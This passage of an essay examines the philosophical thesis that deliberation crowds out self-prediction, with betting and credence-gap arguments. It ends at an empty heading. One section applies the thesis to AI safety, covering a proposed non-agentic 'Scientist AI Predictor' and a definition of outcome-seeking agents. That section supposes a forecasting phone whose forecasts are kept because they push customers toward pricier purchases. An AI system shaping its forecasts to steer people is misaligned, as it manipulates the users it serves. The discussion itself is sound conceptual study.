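# Can a system forecast choices it is involved in without becoming an agent?

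## The question and the terms it needs

Suppose a diner is choosing between red and white wine. A friend who has eaten with her many times can put the chance of red at 70% without anyone finding it strange. Philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether the diner can say the same while she is still making up her mind. In decision theory, the study of how a rational person chooses, the general question is whether someone can treat an action as up to her and at the same time assign a probability to doing it.

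Both answers are somewhat plausible. Alan Hájek, who gives the wine example in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), points out that a person who is deliberating is uncertain what she will do, and that probability is our best theory of uncertainty. The diner knows her own past orders as well as her friend does, and she may also notice a slight leaning towards the red that nobody else can detect. Yet her estimate seems to serve little purpose, because her own choice will make it true or false. The obvious way for her to find out which wine she will have is to choose one.

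The same problem arises with machines. Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, imagine a phone assistant that uses its owner's Facebook likes, restaurant bookings and shopping history to keep updating its probabilities for what the owner might do next. Such a phone can assign a probability to a choice its owner is still making. If the diner has this phone and sees "red, 70%" on the screen, she may take that as a reminder of what she likes and order the red, or she may order the white because she dislikes being predictable. Either way, the forecast has become one of the causes of her choice, and may have changed its own chance of being right.

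Some of the difficulty may arise no matter who makes the prediction. *Does deliberation limit prediction? (2019)* considers the claim that nobody could always predict a free agent's choice, even with full information about the agent and her situation, and even if she used no random procedure to decide.

### Credence, option and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The friend's credence that the diner will have red is 0.7. An option is an action that the person deliberating takes to be hers to do or not do now. Red and white are options for the diner tonight, but next Tuesday's wine and her friend's order are not. Hájek uses "option-credence" for a person's credence, while she is deliberating, that she will take a given option. The two sides disagree about option-credences.

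On the standard account, a rational person picks the option with the highest expected utility. For each option, she multiplies the value of every possible result by its probability and adds up the products. Suppose the diner thinks she has a 0.8 chance of enjoying the red if she orders it and a 0.5 chance of enjoying the white if she orders that. Enjoying the red is worth 10 to her, enjoying the white is worth 12 because it would suit the fish, and a glass she does not enjoy is worth 0.

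Red: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

White: 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 0 = 6

She should order the red. The 0.8 and the 0.5 in this sum are conditional credences, of the form "if I choose red, I will enjoy it". The sum does not include her unconditional credence in "I will choose red", the counterpart of her friend's 0.7. One argument for banning option-credences starts from this omission.

Whether a ban on option-credences undermines the diner's calculation depends on how conditional credence is defined. Textbooks define the credence in B given A as the credence in A-and-B divided by the credence in A. On that definition, if the diner has no credence in "I will choose red", her conditional credence of 0.8 is undefined. Liu and Price point to an alternative in the philosopher Frank Ramsey's *General Propositions and Causality* (1929). Ramsey held that when people deliberate, they ask what will happen if they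 do this or that, and they can have a degree of belief in a result given an action without any definite degree of belief in the action. Because they can make the action true or false, its truth is not for them "an intellectual problem". On this view, conditional credences are basic and don't need to be defined as ratios. Hájek, one of the ban's sharpest critics, has argued against the ratio definition for years on other grounds, so supporters of the ban can use his arguments on this point.

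Keeping the two kinds of credence apart takes some care, however. Say the diner also has an overall credence of 0.71 that she will enjoy her wine tonight, whichever she orders. The probability calculus then gives

P(red) = [P(enjoy) − P(enjoy | white)] / [P(enjoy | red) − P(enjoy | white)] = (0.71 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.7

and she has an option-credence whether she meant to or not. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, draws the consequence: anyone who rules out credences in the options must also rule out unconditional credences in everything whose probability depends on them. Hájek counts this as a serious cost. His example is a man deciding between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, who believes that his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. While he deliberates, the ban forbids him any credence that his wife will worry.

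### The crowding-out thesis

The ban is known as "deliberation crowds out prediction", a slogan coined by the American philosopher Isaac Levi. Rabinowicz distinguishes a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, a person who is choosing does not assign a probability of 0 or 1 to any of her options. In the strong form, she assigns them no probabilities at all. A diner who says "70% red" while deciding violates only the strong form. If she says "certainly red", she violates both, though most people would think she had already decided.

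Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the weak form is "not weak enough", because an event with probability 0 can still be possible. For example, if a fair coin is tossed forever, the share of heads could fail to approach one half, even though the probability of that is 0. Levi requires only that each option remain a serious possibility, meaning consistent with everything the chooser fully believes.

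Both the stronger and weaker forms of the thesis are narrower than the slogan. Neither rules out the friend's 0.7. Most versions also allow the diner to have a credence today about next Tuesday's wine, since Levi lets people treat their own future choices as they treat the choices of others. (The philosopher Frederic Schick disagrees, because people can agonise over a choice long before they have to make it.) Rabinowicz mentions an even milder reading, on which the diner can switch freely between asking what to order and asking what she will order, as long as she does not treat the wine as something to choose and something to predict at the same time.

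Its defenders differ over what goes wrong when someone breaks the rule. Wolfgang Spohn, who put forward the strong form in 1977, wrote that probably anyone would find it "absurd" to suppose that people have probabilities for things under their own control. Hájek replies that he doesn't. Levi is more guarded than Spohn. He allows that a deliberator could have such credences without contradicting herself, but he calls them "a useless epiphenomenon" in her deliberation and holds that she should not use them to calculate expected values. Hájek treats the thesis as a claim that nobody can rationally have option-credences. Katia Vavova, in her reply to Hájek, describes it as the view that a deliberator should not take into account evidence or predictions about what she is likely to do. Hájek's and Vavova's readings differ in the case of the diner with the phone. On Hájek's, she has gone wrong as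 soon as she believes the screen, and on Vavova's, only if she uses the number in her reasoning about what to drink.

Besides Spohn and Levi, the economist Itzhak Gilboa and the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price have held the strong thesis. Price has more recently suggested that deliberators may have option-credences, in a "muted" form that does not guide the decision. The weak thesis has wider support, including from Richard Jeffrey and Alvin Goldman. The main critics of the strong thesis are Rabinowicz, Hájek and James Joyce. The arguments for the strong thesis depend largely on what happens when people bet on their own choices, and one reply to the critics compares the missing credence to the blank on a display that is updating.

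Much formal theory depends on whether the strong thesis is true. Game theorists sometimes assume that all the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of their actions. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations in which a player does a certain thing gives that player's probability for her own act, which the strong thesis rules out. Jeffrey's version of decision theory originally gave a probability to every proposition, including propositions about the agent's own acts. Levi concludes that such theories must be rejected. Rabinowicz thinks most of them could be kept by leaving out the probabilities that the thesis rules out, though he is unsure about the shared starting probabilities.

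Price takes his inspiration from another passage in Ramsey, which Hájek quotes. Ramsey says that what we do now can be a sign of the past to other people, or to ourselves later, but that to us as we act it bears only on the future. In that sense, "my present action is an ultimate and the only ultimate contingency". A friend who sees the diner order red may infer that she arrived in a good mood, but it would be odd for the diner to order red to find out what mood she arrived in. Ramsey did allow that people can wonder about their own later conduct ("Shall I be able to keep it up?"), but only by standing apart from their future selves. Hájek finds no argument for the thesis here. He says the remark shows at most that the person choosing can't use evidence from the past, and she may have evidence of a different kind. That seems right as far as it goes. Ramsey describes how a choice looks to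 the person making it, and a further premise is needed to conclude that she can't assign it a probability.

### Two meanings of "agent"

Levi also put the slogan another way, "To be an agent crowds out being a predictor." *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, the Scientist AI Predictor, that would estimate probabilities for statements about the world, including statements about what people will do and what its own answers will lead to. The paper argues that the system could do this without being an agent. Levi and the paper use the word "agent" differently, so Levi's slogan does not support this argument, even though it sounds as if a thing must be either an agent or a predictor.

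Levi's agent is a deliberator, one who treats what it will do as its own decision. Liu and Price (2019) develop this idea in *Heart of DARCness*, drawing on the philosopher Richard Moran. They describe an agent as, roughly, whatever takes responsibility for its own actions and beliefs. Their example is a guest at a bed and breakfast. When the owner asks whether the guest will have toast today, the answer is a commitment, and she may charge for toast that the guest ordered and did not eat. A phone in the guest's pocket might predict the order very well, but it isn't responsible for the order, so it is no more a part of that agent than the owner is. Liu and Price concede that someone could call guest and phone together an "extended agent", and that the crowding-out thesis would not hold for it, so part of the dispute is over what the word "agent" covers.

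In AI safety, "agent" usually means an outcome-seeking system, one whose outputs are selected because of what they bring about. The standard test is to change the effects of the outputs and see whether the outputs change too. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its way of acting if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would not change its size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

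In their worked example, a mouse is in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Heading right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left gets it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter swaps the odds and the mouse can learn of the change, a mouse that is trying to get the cheese will start heading left.

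Later work on AI uses the word in much the same way. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory (2025)* builds its account of "functional agency" on this definition, and *AI Safety (2026)* describes the Scientist AI design as separating prediction from "outcome-seeking agency". The short form of the definition needs some care with forecasters, because a forecaster that allows for its readers' reactions will also change its output when those reactions change, in order to stay accurate. Whether a system is outcome-seeking depends on why its output changes, and Kenton and colleagues likewise describe an agent as choosing an action because it expects a desirable outcome from it.

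A choice can belong to a deliberator without being outcome-seeking in this sense. Suppose the diner likes the two wines equally. Hájek insists that she still faces a genuine choice, which she might make by tossing a coin. It is hers to settle, and yet nothing about what red would bring about selected it over white. (She remains an agent by the test of Kenton and colleagues, since she would switch if she learned that the red was vinegar. It is this particular pick that owes nothing to its results.)

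Reinforcement learning provides the reverse case. A training process adjusts a system's behaviour according to the rewards that behaviour earns. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent, because in a different environment it would produce a different policy. They generally do not count the finished policy, which can no longer adapt. The training process plainly selects behaviour for its results, but it is much harder to find anything in the process that regards a choice as its own or could answer for one.

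The crowding-out thesis is therefore about deliberators, and it does not rule out an outcome-seeking system that holds forecasts of its own outputs. Showing that a predictor is not outcome-seeking also leaves open whether any of its outputs are its own to settle. If the maker of the diner's phone fitted it only to her past orders, the phone does not seem to be an agent in either sense. If the maker had instead kept whichever forecasts led customers to buy more expensive bottles, the phone would still have no wine to choose, but it would display its number because of what that number gets her to order.

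## A bet on one's own choice

A common way to find out how strongly someone believes something is to see what she will bet on it. Ramsey thought this method basically sound, and he counted ordinary actions as bets. Liu and Price quote his remark that whenever we go to the station, we are betting that a train will run.

A bet here has a price, which the buyer pays whatever happens, and a prize, which she collects if she wins. Her betting rate is the highest price she would pay divided by the prize. In an example from Rabinowicz, someone who would pay up to 90 for a prize of 200 has a betting rate of 90/200 = 0.45, so on this method her credence is also 0.45. The rate should stay the same whatever the size of the bet, at least while the sums are small enough that each unit of money is worth the same to her. For example, someone who would pay 1 for a bet that pays 3 if it rains should also be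 willing to pay 0.1 for one that pays 0.3.

Spohn and Levi both argued that this method breaks down when people bet on their own choices, and that option-credences break down with it.

### The same odds at different stakes

Spohn (1977) made the point briefly in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, and a numerical example makes it easier to see. Suppose that tonight the red wine is worth 10 to the diner and the white 9, and that bets pay out in the same units. Without a bet, she chooses the red.

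Her friend now offers her a bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she chooses the white. Winning would leave her 2 better off, which makes the white worth 11, so she takes the bet and drinks the white. If the bet had cost 0.1 and paid 0.3, the white would have been worth only 9.2, and she would have done better to refuse the bet and drink the red.

| What she does | Bet on white: costs 1, pays 3 | Bet on white: costs 0.1, pays 0.3 |
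|---|---|---|
| Refuses the bet, has the red | 10 | 10 |
| Refuses the bet, has the white | 9 | 9 |
| Takes the bet, has the red | 9 | 9.9 |
| Takes the bet, has the white | 11 | 9.2 |

The price is a third of the prize in both columns, so the odds are the same. If these were bets on rain and her credence in rain were 0.4, the larger bet would be worth 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 to her and the smaller one 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.02, so she would take either. When the bet is on her choosing the white, she takes it only if the net gain is more than 1, the amount by which she prefers the red. She would pay 8 for a prize of 10 (80% of the prize) but would not pay 0.1 for a prize of 1 (10%). No credence in "I will choose the white" is consistent with both decisions. Spohn concludes that a person's readiness to bet on an act depends only on what she stands to gain, and so does not express a probability for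 the act.

Rabinowicz found that Spohn's argument tacitly assumes the diner is certain that she will act rationally. She takes the first bet because she expects to go on and choose the white, but betting on the white is not the same as deciding to drink it. If she has any doubt that she will follow through, the price of the bet matters again. The bet that costs 1 leaves her with 11 if she chooses the white and 9 if she chooses the red, so it is worth taking only if she is more than 50% sure that she will choose the white. The bet that costs 8 and pays 10 has the same net gain of 2, but it leaves her with 11 or 2, so she would need to be more than 8/9 sure. A person who is certain that she will act rationally, and who can work out what the rational choice is, is also certain what she will choose. That conflicts with even the weak form of the crowding-out thesis, which Spohn surely did not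 mean to give up.

But Rabinowicz shows that the argument does not need the certainty. When nobody has offered the diner a bet, she thinks she is unlikely to have the white. Once her friend offers the large bet, she thinks she will probably take it and then probably have the white. The offer has raised the probability that her response to it was meant to measure. Her betting rate is a disposition to take certain bets if someone offers them, and that disposition should not depend on whether anyone does.

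In this form the argument may rule out too much. A large enough bet that the diner will drink white next Tuesday would also change what she expects to drink then, and most people on both sides want to allow her a credence about that. Spohn was reluctant to allow it in 1977. He denied that the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter" expresses a probability for an act. He took it to mean that he was unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, for instance because the temperature had risen above 20 degrees or someone had offered him 1,000 marks to do it. According to Rabinowicz, Spohn had changed his mind by 1999 and let people assign probabilities to their future acts.

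To separate the two cases, Rabinowicz suggests a bet that the diner will forget as soon as she has made it. Such a bet on next Tuesday's wine gives her no new reason to choose the white when Tuesday comes, so the price she would pay for it still reflects how likely she thinks that choice is. This doesn't work for tonight's wine, because she decides on the bet and the wine together and has no time to forget.

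Rabinowicz, a critic of the strong thesis, grants that a deliberator has no betting rates for her options, but he does not accept that she therefore has no credences in them. He concludes that credences and betting rates differ whenever the offer of a bet affects the event the bet is about. Hájek gives an example in which nobody is deliberating. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, as he does every night. If he stood to win a million dollars for falling asleep, he would still be awake at five in the morning. He would price that bet much lower than his present confidence suggests, but it would be odd to infer that he has no credence now about whether he will sleep. James Joyce similarly objects to Levi that the case for crowding out relies on a flawed model of how belief is measured.

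One can resist this reply by treating betting as the definition of credence and not just as a way of measuring it. Liu and Price describe Ramsey's theory this way, comparing it to a bank of switches, each of which accepts or declines one gamble. The agent is free to set every switch, and an observer can work out from the settings her credences and how much she values the prizes. The observer learns nothing more about her beliefs from a gamble on the position of one of the switches, because that gamble only adds a reward for setting the switch one way. Within Ramsey's theory, then, the diner has no credence in her present options, though she may have one about next Tuesday. Liu and Price add that it is trivial to extend the theory to give her credences in her present options too.

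Spohn's argument therefore succeeds against option-credences if a credence is just a pattern of choices among bets. If a credence is a state of mind that bets usually reveal, the argument shows only that bets fail to reveal it in this case. The sleep example favours the second view, because people still have an opinion about something after a bet becomes a bad way to measure it.

### Levi's argument from vacuity

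Spohn said that bets at small stakes reveal a person's credences, and small stakes do restore a steady betting rate. If no prize is larger than 1, no bet on the white can make the diner prefer it, so she will pay nothing for one. She will pay any price below the full prize for a bet on the red, since she is going to have the red anyway. Her betting rates are then 0 for the white and 1 for the red, and Levi's argument begins from the rate of 1.

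Let the friend offer a prize of 3 if the diner chooses the red, at a price of P. Levi treats this as one decision with four options:

Red with the bet: 10 + 3 − P

Red without the bet: 10

White with the bet: 9 − P

White without the bet: 9

For any price below 3, red with the bet is the best of the four options. At exactly 3 it ties with red alone, so she still has no reason to refuse the bet. The most she will pay is therefore the full prize of 3, which makes her betting rate 1.

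Now suppose that her betting rate is her credence. Then her credence that she will have the red is 1. Levi thinks this must also be absolute certainty, rather than the near-certainty that an endless run of coin tosses will come up about half heads, because the highest price she would pay for the bet is exactly the prize. So she fully believes that she will have the red. By Levi's version of the weak thesis, an action is an option for her only if her full beliefs leave it open. The white is therefore no longer an option, which leaves only the red.

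The same thing happens with longer menus. If two wines are equally good and a third is worse, she should pay up to the full prize for a bet that she will choose one of the two good ones. That makes her certain that she will not have the third, so the third was never an option. In every case, the options open to her are exactly the ones it would be rational to choose, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi calls this result "death to any non trivial account of rational choice", because he wants people to be able to use the principles to police themselves, which they can do only if some of the options open to them are ones they ought to reject. To avoid the result, he gives up the assumption that a deliberator has credences of this kind in her options.

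Levi says this conclusion depends on equating credence with betting rate, which he had always intended but did not state when he published the argument in two chapters of *The Covenant of Reason* (1997). He also accepts that someone could escape the conclusion by agreeing that the principles of choice never rule anything out. He forbids only a credence in an option that also serves as a fair betting rate.

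He has good reason not to want option-credences used that way. Suppose the diner has a credence of 0.7 that she will have the red, and uses it to price the bet. She values a prize of 3 at 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, so she refuses to pay 2.5. But she could have paid 2.5, ordered the red she wanted anyway and come out 0.5 ahead. Even if the 0.7 is well founded, it is the wrong number for pricing the bet, because she decides whether she wins.

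### Whether the bet can stand alone

Rabinowicz objects to the first part of the argument, where the diner is willing to pay the full prize for the bet. He agrees that she would pay 3 for the bet if she took it together with the red, but it does not follow that she would pay 3 for the bet on its own. At that price she cannot gain anything, and if there is even a 5% chance that she will have the white, she loses 0.15 on average. He compares her to a motorist stuck behind a slow car, who is ready to pull out and accelerate but would not accelerate if he had doubts about pulling out. Rabinowicz thinks a betting rate should reflect what bet she is willing to take, "period", rather than what she would take as part of a package.

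Levi answers that the case rules out such doubts. "Have the red and take the bet" is by assumption one of the diner's options, and something counts as an option only if choosing it would bring it about. If she could choose the package and still doubt that she would have the red, the package wouldn't be an option for her, and the case would be a different one. Levi can make sense of considering the bet on its own only if the diner has no control over the wine, perhaps because the waiter will choose it, and decides only whether to bet. Her preference for the red is then irrelevant to the bet, and she can have whatever credence the evidence supports. But she isn't deliberating about the wine, so this isn't a case of having a credence about a choice while deliberating about it.

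Levi seems to be right about the package, though this point also weakens his argument. If the price of 3 comes from the diner's power to choose the red, it reflects which wine she prefers, not how likely she thinks she is to drink it. Levi agrees that a betting rate in this context, if there is one, "does not reveal a degree of belief". Neither he nor Rabinowicz thinks that the rate of 1 is her credence. Rabinowicz infers that she may have a credence that the rate does not measure, while Levi infers that she has none worth having, because he thinks of a credence as something people use to work out expected values, and therefore fair bets.

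The gap between betting rates and credences widens further when two options are tied. Rabinowicz supposes that the red and the white are both worth 10 and that the diner may bet on either wine but not both. If she pays the full prize for a bet on the red and then has the red, she loses nothing, and the same is true of the white. By Levi's method her betting rate should be 1 for each, which is impossible if the rates are probabilities. Levi replies that no rational person would pay the full prize for bets on both wines, and that knowing the two are equally good fixes only a rate of 1 for "the red or the white", not the highest price for either. This reply does not quite address Rabinowicz's case, in which she can buy only one of the bets and loses nothing by paying the full prize for it.

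### How sure a rational chooser has to be

Hájek also objects to the certainty that Levi's argument gives the diner. He says a rational person does not have to be certain that she is rational, because this is a contingent matter for which she has limited evidence. He adds that even if she is rational now, she may be irrational when the time comes to choose, or may never choose at all. Hájek lists "she must be certain that she will choose rationally" among Levi's premises, but in Levi's text it is a result that follows from the betting rate of 1. The objection is still a reason to doubt the derivation. If reasonable people are less than certain of their own rationality, and equating credence with betting rate makes them certain of it, the equation is probably wrong.

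Even if the diner is certain that she will choose well, she may not yet know which choice is the good one. She might need to ask what is in the sauce before she knows which wine is worth 10. Until then she would pay the full prize for a bet on "whichever wine is better", but not for a bet on "the red", and both wines remain serious possibilities for her. Levi could say that he has in mind an ideally rational person, who sees the answer at once. Hájek replies that such a person doesn't deliberate, so the slogan should be that rationality crowds out deliberation. This objection seriously weakens Levi's argument, because his example starts with a person who already strictly prefers one option, when most of what people ordinarily call deliberation is over. At best, his argument covers the moment between working out which option is better and choosing it.

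If the two wines are equally good, rational choice rules out neither, yet Hájek insists that the diner has a real choice to make. If she makes it by tossing a coin that she knows to be fair, he thinks rationality requires her to have a credence of ½ in choosing each wine. A defender of the thesis might say that her option is then to toss the coin, and that the ½ is a credence about how the coin will land. Levi can also accept that the principles of choice sometimes rule out nothing, since he needs only that they rule something out in some cases.

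Hájek also questions the move from "she is certain that she won't have the white" to "the white is not an option for her". A person who is certain that she will have the red is still able to order the white, so it is still available in the ordinary sense. She could also still use the principles of choice to check that the red is better. Levi uses "available" in a special sense, counting an option as available only if her full beliefs leave it open. Rabinowicz calls this restriction controversial and grants it only for the sake of argument.

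The argument depends most on the step that equates credence with betting rate. Without it, the diner's betting rate of 1 does not make her certain of anything, the white remains open to her in Levi's sense as well as the ordinary one, and the principles of choice can still rule out ordering it. Hájek doubts that Levi believes the two are equal. According to a well-known argument, anyone who does not update her credences in the standard way will accept a series of bets that she considers individually fair but that together guarantee a loss. Levi replied in 1988 that such a person would see the loss coming and refuse some of the bets. His reply implies that people can have a credence without being willing to bet at the matching rate.

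If credences can differ from betting rates, Levi needs another reason to object to option-credences that no bet reveals. His reason is that they would be useless to a deliberator, as Spohn had argued in 1977.

### Credences with no work to do

Spohn argues that a person deciding what to do needs to know how much she likes each act open to her. That depends on what she thinks would result from each act and how much she likes those results. She never needs a probability for the act itself, just as the diner did not need the 0.7 on the evening when the white suited the fish. Spohn told Rabinowicz that he thinks this argument, more than the one about bets, makes the strong thesis so plausible.

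Most of Spohn's paper compares formal decision theories on this basis. Leonard Savage's theory assigns probabilities to states of the world that do not depend on what the agent does. Peter Fishburn's theory drops that restriction and gives each act its own probabilities for the consequences. Spohn thought Fishburn's theory the most natural of those he examined. He rejected Jeffrey's because it assigns probabilities to the acts themselves.

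Hájek points out that some decision theories do have a place for option-credences. Jeffrey's, on its usual reading, requires them because it defines conditional credence as a ratio. However, the diner's credence in "I will have the red" doesn't affect the red's value, as long as it is above zero. If it is 0.7, her credence that she will have the red and enjoy it is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and her credence that she will enjoy it given that she has it is 0.56/0.7 = 0.8. If it is 0.1, the ratio is 0.08/0.1 = 0.8. The red is worth 8 to her in both cases.

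Spohn seems right, then, that the diner can rank her wines without knowing how likely she is to order each one. He also makes the much stronger claim that there is "no sense" in ascribing such probabilities to her, because nobody could discover them from her choices or preferences. The critics have several answers to this claim.

Hájek borrows a comparison from the philosopher Edward Elliott. In Savage's theory, the value an agent places on states of the world plays no part in her decision, because her actions don't affect which state is actual. Yet the diner can still prefer a dry walk home to a wet one. If she can have that preference without it helping her decide, she may also be able to have a credence about her own order that doesn't help her decide. Hájek adds that credences serve primarily to record uncertainty and only secondarily to guide decisions.

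Rabinowicz tries to show that a suitable betting arrangement could, at least in principle, reveal option-credences. The diner agrees to a price and a prize for a bet on the red without knowing whether her friend will make her buy the bet or sell it, so the agreement gives her no reason to favour either wine. Suppose her credence in the red is 0.7 and the prize is 10. At a price of 7, buying and selling each have an expected value of 0. At a price of 6, buying has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 6 = 1, and selling has an expected value of −1. If she judges the agreement by the worse of the two, she will accept it only at a price of 7, which reveals her credence of 0.7.

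Rabinowicz admits that the arrangement is hardly practical. If she even slightly suspects that she will be the buyer, she has a reason to order the red. The result also depends on a disputed rule for choosing without probabilities, and he notes that under Levi's own rule she should decline. Still, the example partly answers Spohn, because it describes a possible choice that would depend on her option-credence.

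Rabinowicz also asks why a deliberator should get rid of a credence merely because she doesn't need it. The diner may have formed her 0.7 on good evidence before she sat down, and opening the menu doesn't undermine that evidence. (Hájek objects, relatedly, that her credence would have to vanish when she starts to deliberate and come back when she stops.) Rabinowicz adds that such a credence can be useful, since someone with a long wine list and little time can skip the pages from which she is very unlikely to order. Spohn replied that this treats decision theory as an account of how people deliberate, which is "something entirely different", and that no adequate theory of that process exists. That may be a fair defence of his decision models, but people can still have option-credences and use them to manage their time.

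Spohn and Levi's arguments support only a rule about how to use credences about one's own choices. Someone deciding between two options should not price a bet on one of them by her credence that she will take it, and she normally doesn't need that credence to work out which option is better. Levi's phrase "useless epiphenomenon" means little more than this, and none of the replies refutes it. But it doesn't follow that the diner has no such credence, or that she is irrational if she has one.

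Joyce, who rejects the strong thesis, accepts much of the rule. He thinks that people's beliefs about their own acts don't justify those acts, but that no one can explain how a decision leads to an act without referring to those beliefs. In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) says the rule lapses when information about what a person is likely to do changes what she expects her acts to cause. Otherwise, that information is irrelevant to her decision. The diner can ignore her 0.7 because it has no bearing on how the red will taste. But a fugitive whose pursuer is good at predicting where he will hide cannot ignore his own leanings, because they are evidence of where the pursuer will look.

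## An arrivals board that is updating

Even if no bet can reveal the diner's credence that she will have the red, anyone who denies that she has one must explain what happened to the credence she had earlier. On the way to the restaurant she could say "probably red", as her friend could, and once she has ordered she can say "certainly red". According to the crowding-out thesis, she can say neither while she is reading the menu, so her beliefs have a gap for those few minutes.

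### What a gap would cost

Hájek has argued for years that some propositions have no probability, usually with examples from advanced mathematics or metaphysics. But the crowding-out thesis would create such gaps every time someone chose from a menu, and he thinks that would do serious damage.

He objects first to how the gap would open and close. On the standard view, people revise their credences by conditionalization, which means that after learning E, a person's new credence in X is her old credence in X given E. Suppose that until seven o'clock the diner has a credence of ½ that she will choose the red. She then starts deliberating, and at ten past she settles on the red. At seven she loses her credence of ½, although she has learned nothing that counts against it. At ten past she gains a credence of 1. By then she has learned what she has decided, but she can't get the new credence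 by conditionalization because she no longer has an old one to start from.

The gap would also extend to earlier times. The Reflection Principle says that a person's credence now should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. If the diner knows at noon that at seven she will have no credence in the red, she has nothing to average, so it seems she should have none at noon either.

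The loss of credence would spread to other subjects too. If a man's wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, he can have no credence about whether she will worry while he deliberates. Hájek adds a man whose twin faces the same decision and who believes his twin will choose as he does. He can have no credence about his twin's choice while he deliberates. Someone choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday, who expects to choose the same way next Tuesday, also loses her credence about next week's choice, which most defenders of the thesis want her to keep.

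In Hájek's oddest case, a woman knows a great deal about two people who are each making a decision, and she knows that she is one of them but not which. If she has credences about both decisions, one of them is about her own, which the ban forbids. She has no reason to treat the two people differently, so she must give up both credences. Being 99.9% sure that she is the first person hardly helps, because she can be certain of obeying the ban only if she has no credence about either decision.

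### Evidence and authority

Price has offered two arguments for accepting the gap anyway. The first is that, from her own point of view, a deliberator has no evidence about how she will choose, rather than evidence she should ignore. He concludes that if credences should reflect evidence, she should have no credence about her choice.

Hájek replies that the diner does have evidence: her past orders, the choices of people like her, and any leaning she notices in herself. He also doubts that having no evidence means having no credence. Someone in the middle of a maze, with no clue whether left or right is better, might reasonably start with a credence of ½ for each.

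Price's second argument is that a deliberator has a special authority over her own actions, which "trumps" any mere prediction of them and leaves the prediction unjustified. If the friend says "70% red" and the diner says "I'm having the white", the friend has to defer to the diner. Hájek accepts this authority but argues that the onlookers, rather than the diner, should then give up their credences, because the onlookers lack crucial information.

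This reply is only partly right to treat authority as a kind of information. The diner can overrule her friend because she will get whatever she orders, and she could do so even if her friend knew her habits better than she did. Until she decides, her authority gives her no information about the result, so it doesn't make her a better forecaster than her friend. But Price still needs to explain why it should leave her unable to forecast at all.

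### Waiting for the new display

In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price answer Hájek by arguing that gaps like these are ordinary. Someone meeting a passenger at an airport sees on the arrivals board that the flight is 45 minutes late. The flaps then spin and stop at a delay of 90 minutes. While they were spinning, the board showed no arrival time. A satnav has no route while it is recalculating. At a tennis match in 2016, a player encouraged his opponent to challenge an "out" call, and nobody could say who had won the point until the review was over. In each case the earlier state may be on record, but people should normally wait for the new one.

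People have such gaps as well. Before lunch, Miss Marple is 75% confident that the butler did it. At lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon working out what it means. A constable who reports that afternoon that she is 75% confident would be misleading his superiors, but he has no better number. Real people take time to conditionalize, although textbooks treat it as instantaneous, so even someone who follows the rule perfectly will sometimes be between credences.

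Marple's gap spreads to related credences, as the diner's does. If she thinks that a guilty butler would probably kill again, her credence in a second murder is also on hold. If she realises that the butler is a man she once saw in a hat shop, her credence about that man is on hold too. And if she knew at breakfast that new evidence would turn up at lunch, the Reflection Principle would leave her with no credence at breakfast, before she had learned anything. Liu and Price conclude that nobody should read the principle so literally.

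This is a good answer to the complaint that gaps spread, since nobody thinks Marple is irrational, but a weaker answer to the complaint that the diner's credence vanishes for no reason. Marple suspends judgement because she has found something out, whereas the diner has only opened a menu, and Liu and Price admit the difference. Marple's gap also lasts only while she is thinking, so a fast enough detective would barely have one, but Spohn's and Levi's arguments don't depend on how fast anyone thinks.

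Two imaginary creatures help separate a practical limit from a deeper one. Partial Dice Head has a coin inside it and moves left on heads and right on tails. While the coin is in the air, the creature can still consider the evidence and give each direction 50%. Total Dice Head has no coin, so it unplugs its processor and tosses that, and it can't consider anything until the processor is back in place. If choosing takes up all of a person's attention, people are like Total Dice Head. But that would only be a practical limit of how people are built, and a phone could make up for it.

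Neither creature seems to be deciding anything. In *Physical grounds for causal perspectivalism*, Milburn and Shrapnel (2020) model a machine that learns about causes by trying actions at random and recording what follows. An outsider could give every action the same probability, but Milburn and Shrapnel similarly concede that it would be hard to say that the machine controls those actions, and that the model is too simple to explain what it is to will something. So whether a system can forecast its own behaviour is a separate question from whether it has a choice to make.

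Liu and Price come closer to addressing the second question by comparing the arrivals board with the tennis match. An airport could fit a small screen beside the flaps to show the latest time from the same data while the flaps turned. The gap would disappear, and it wouldn't matter much whether people called the combination an arrivals board.

The same approach does not work in tennis. Hawk-Eye, the review system, makes the final decision on a challenge. While the crowd waits, a spectator could use a phone to judge whether the ball was out, and its answer might match Hawk-Eye's 99 times in 100. The phone would still have no part in the umpiring, because Hawk-Eye's ruling would decide the point when the two differed. If the organisers made the phone's answer final instead, the players would have to wait for it.

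An arrivals board reports a time that depends on the aircraft, so any other accurate source can replace it. Hawk-Eye's ruling decides who wins the point, even if the cameras have made a mistake, and a forecast of the ruling can't do that. The diner's order is like the ruling because it determines whether she gets a glass of wine. Her friend's 0.7, her phone's 0.7, and her own 0.7 if she has one are forecasts of the order, so they can't determine that.

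This explains what is right in Price's argument from authority, but it isn't enough to establish the crowding-out thesis. A judge who is still hearing a case has sole authority over the verdict, and she can at the same time think that she will probably acquit. Her forecast doesn't acquit anyone, and it will have been wrong if she changes her mind.

### Looking through the question

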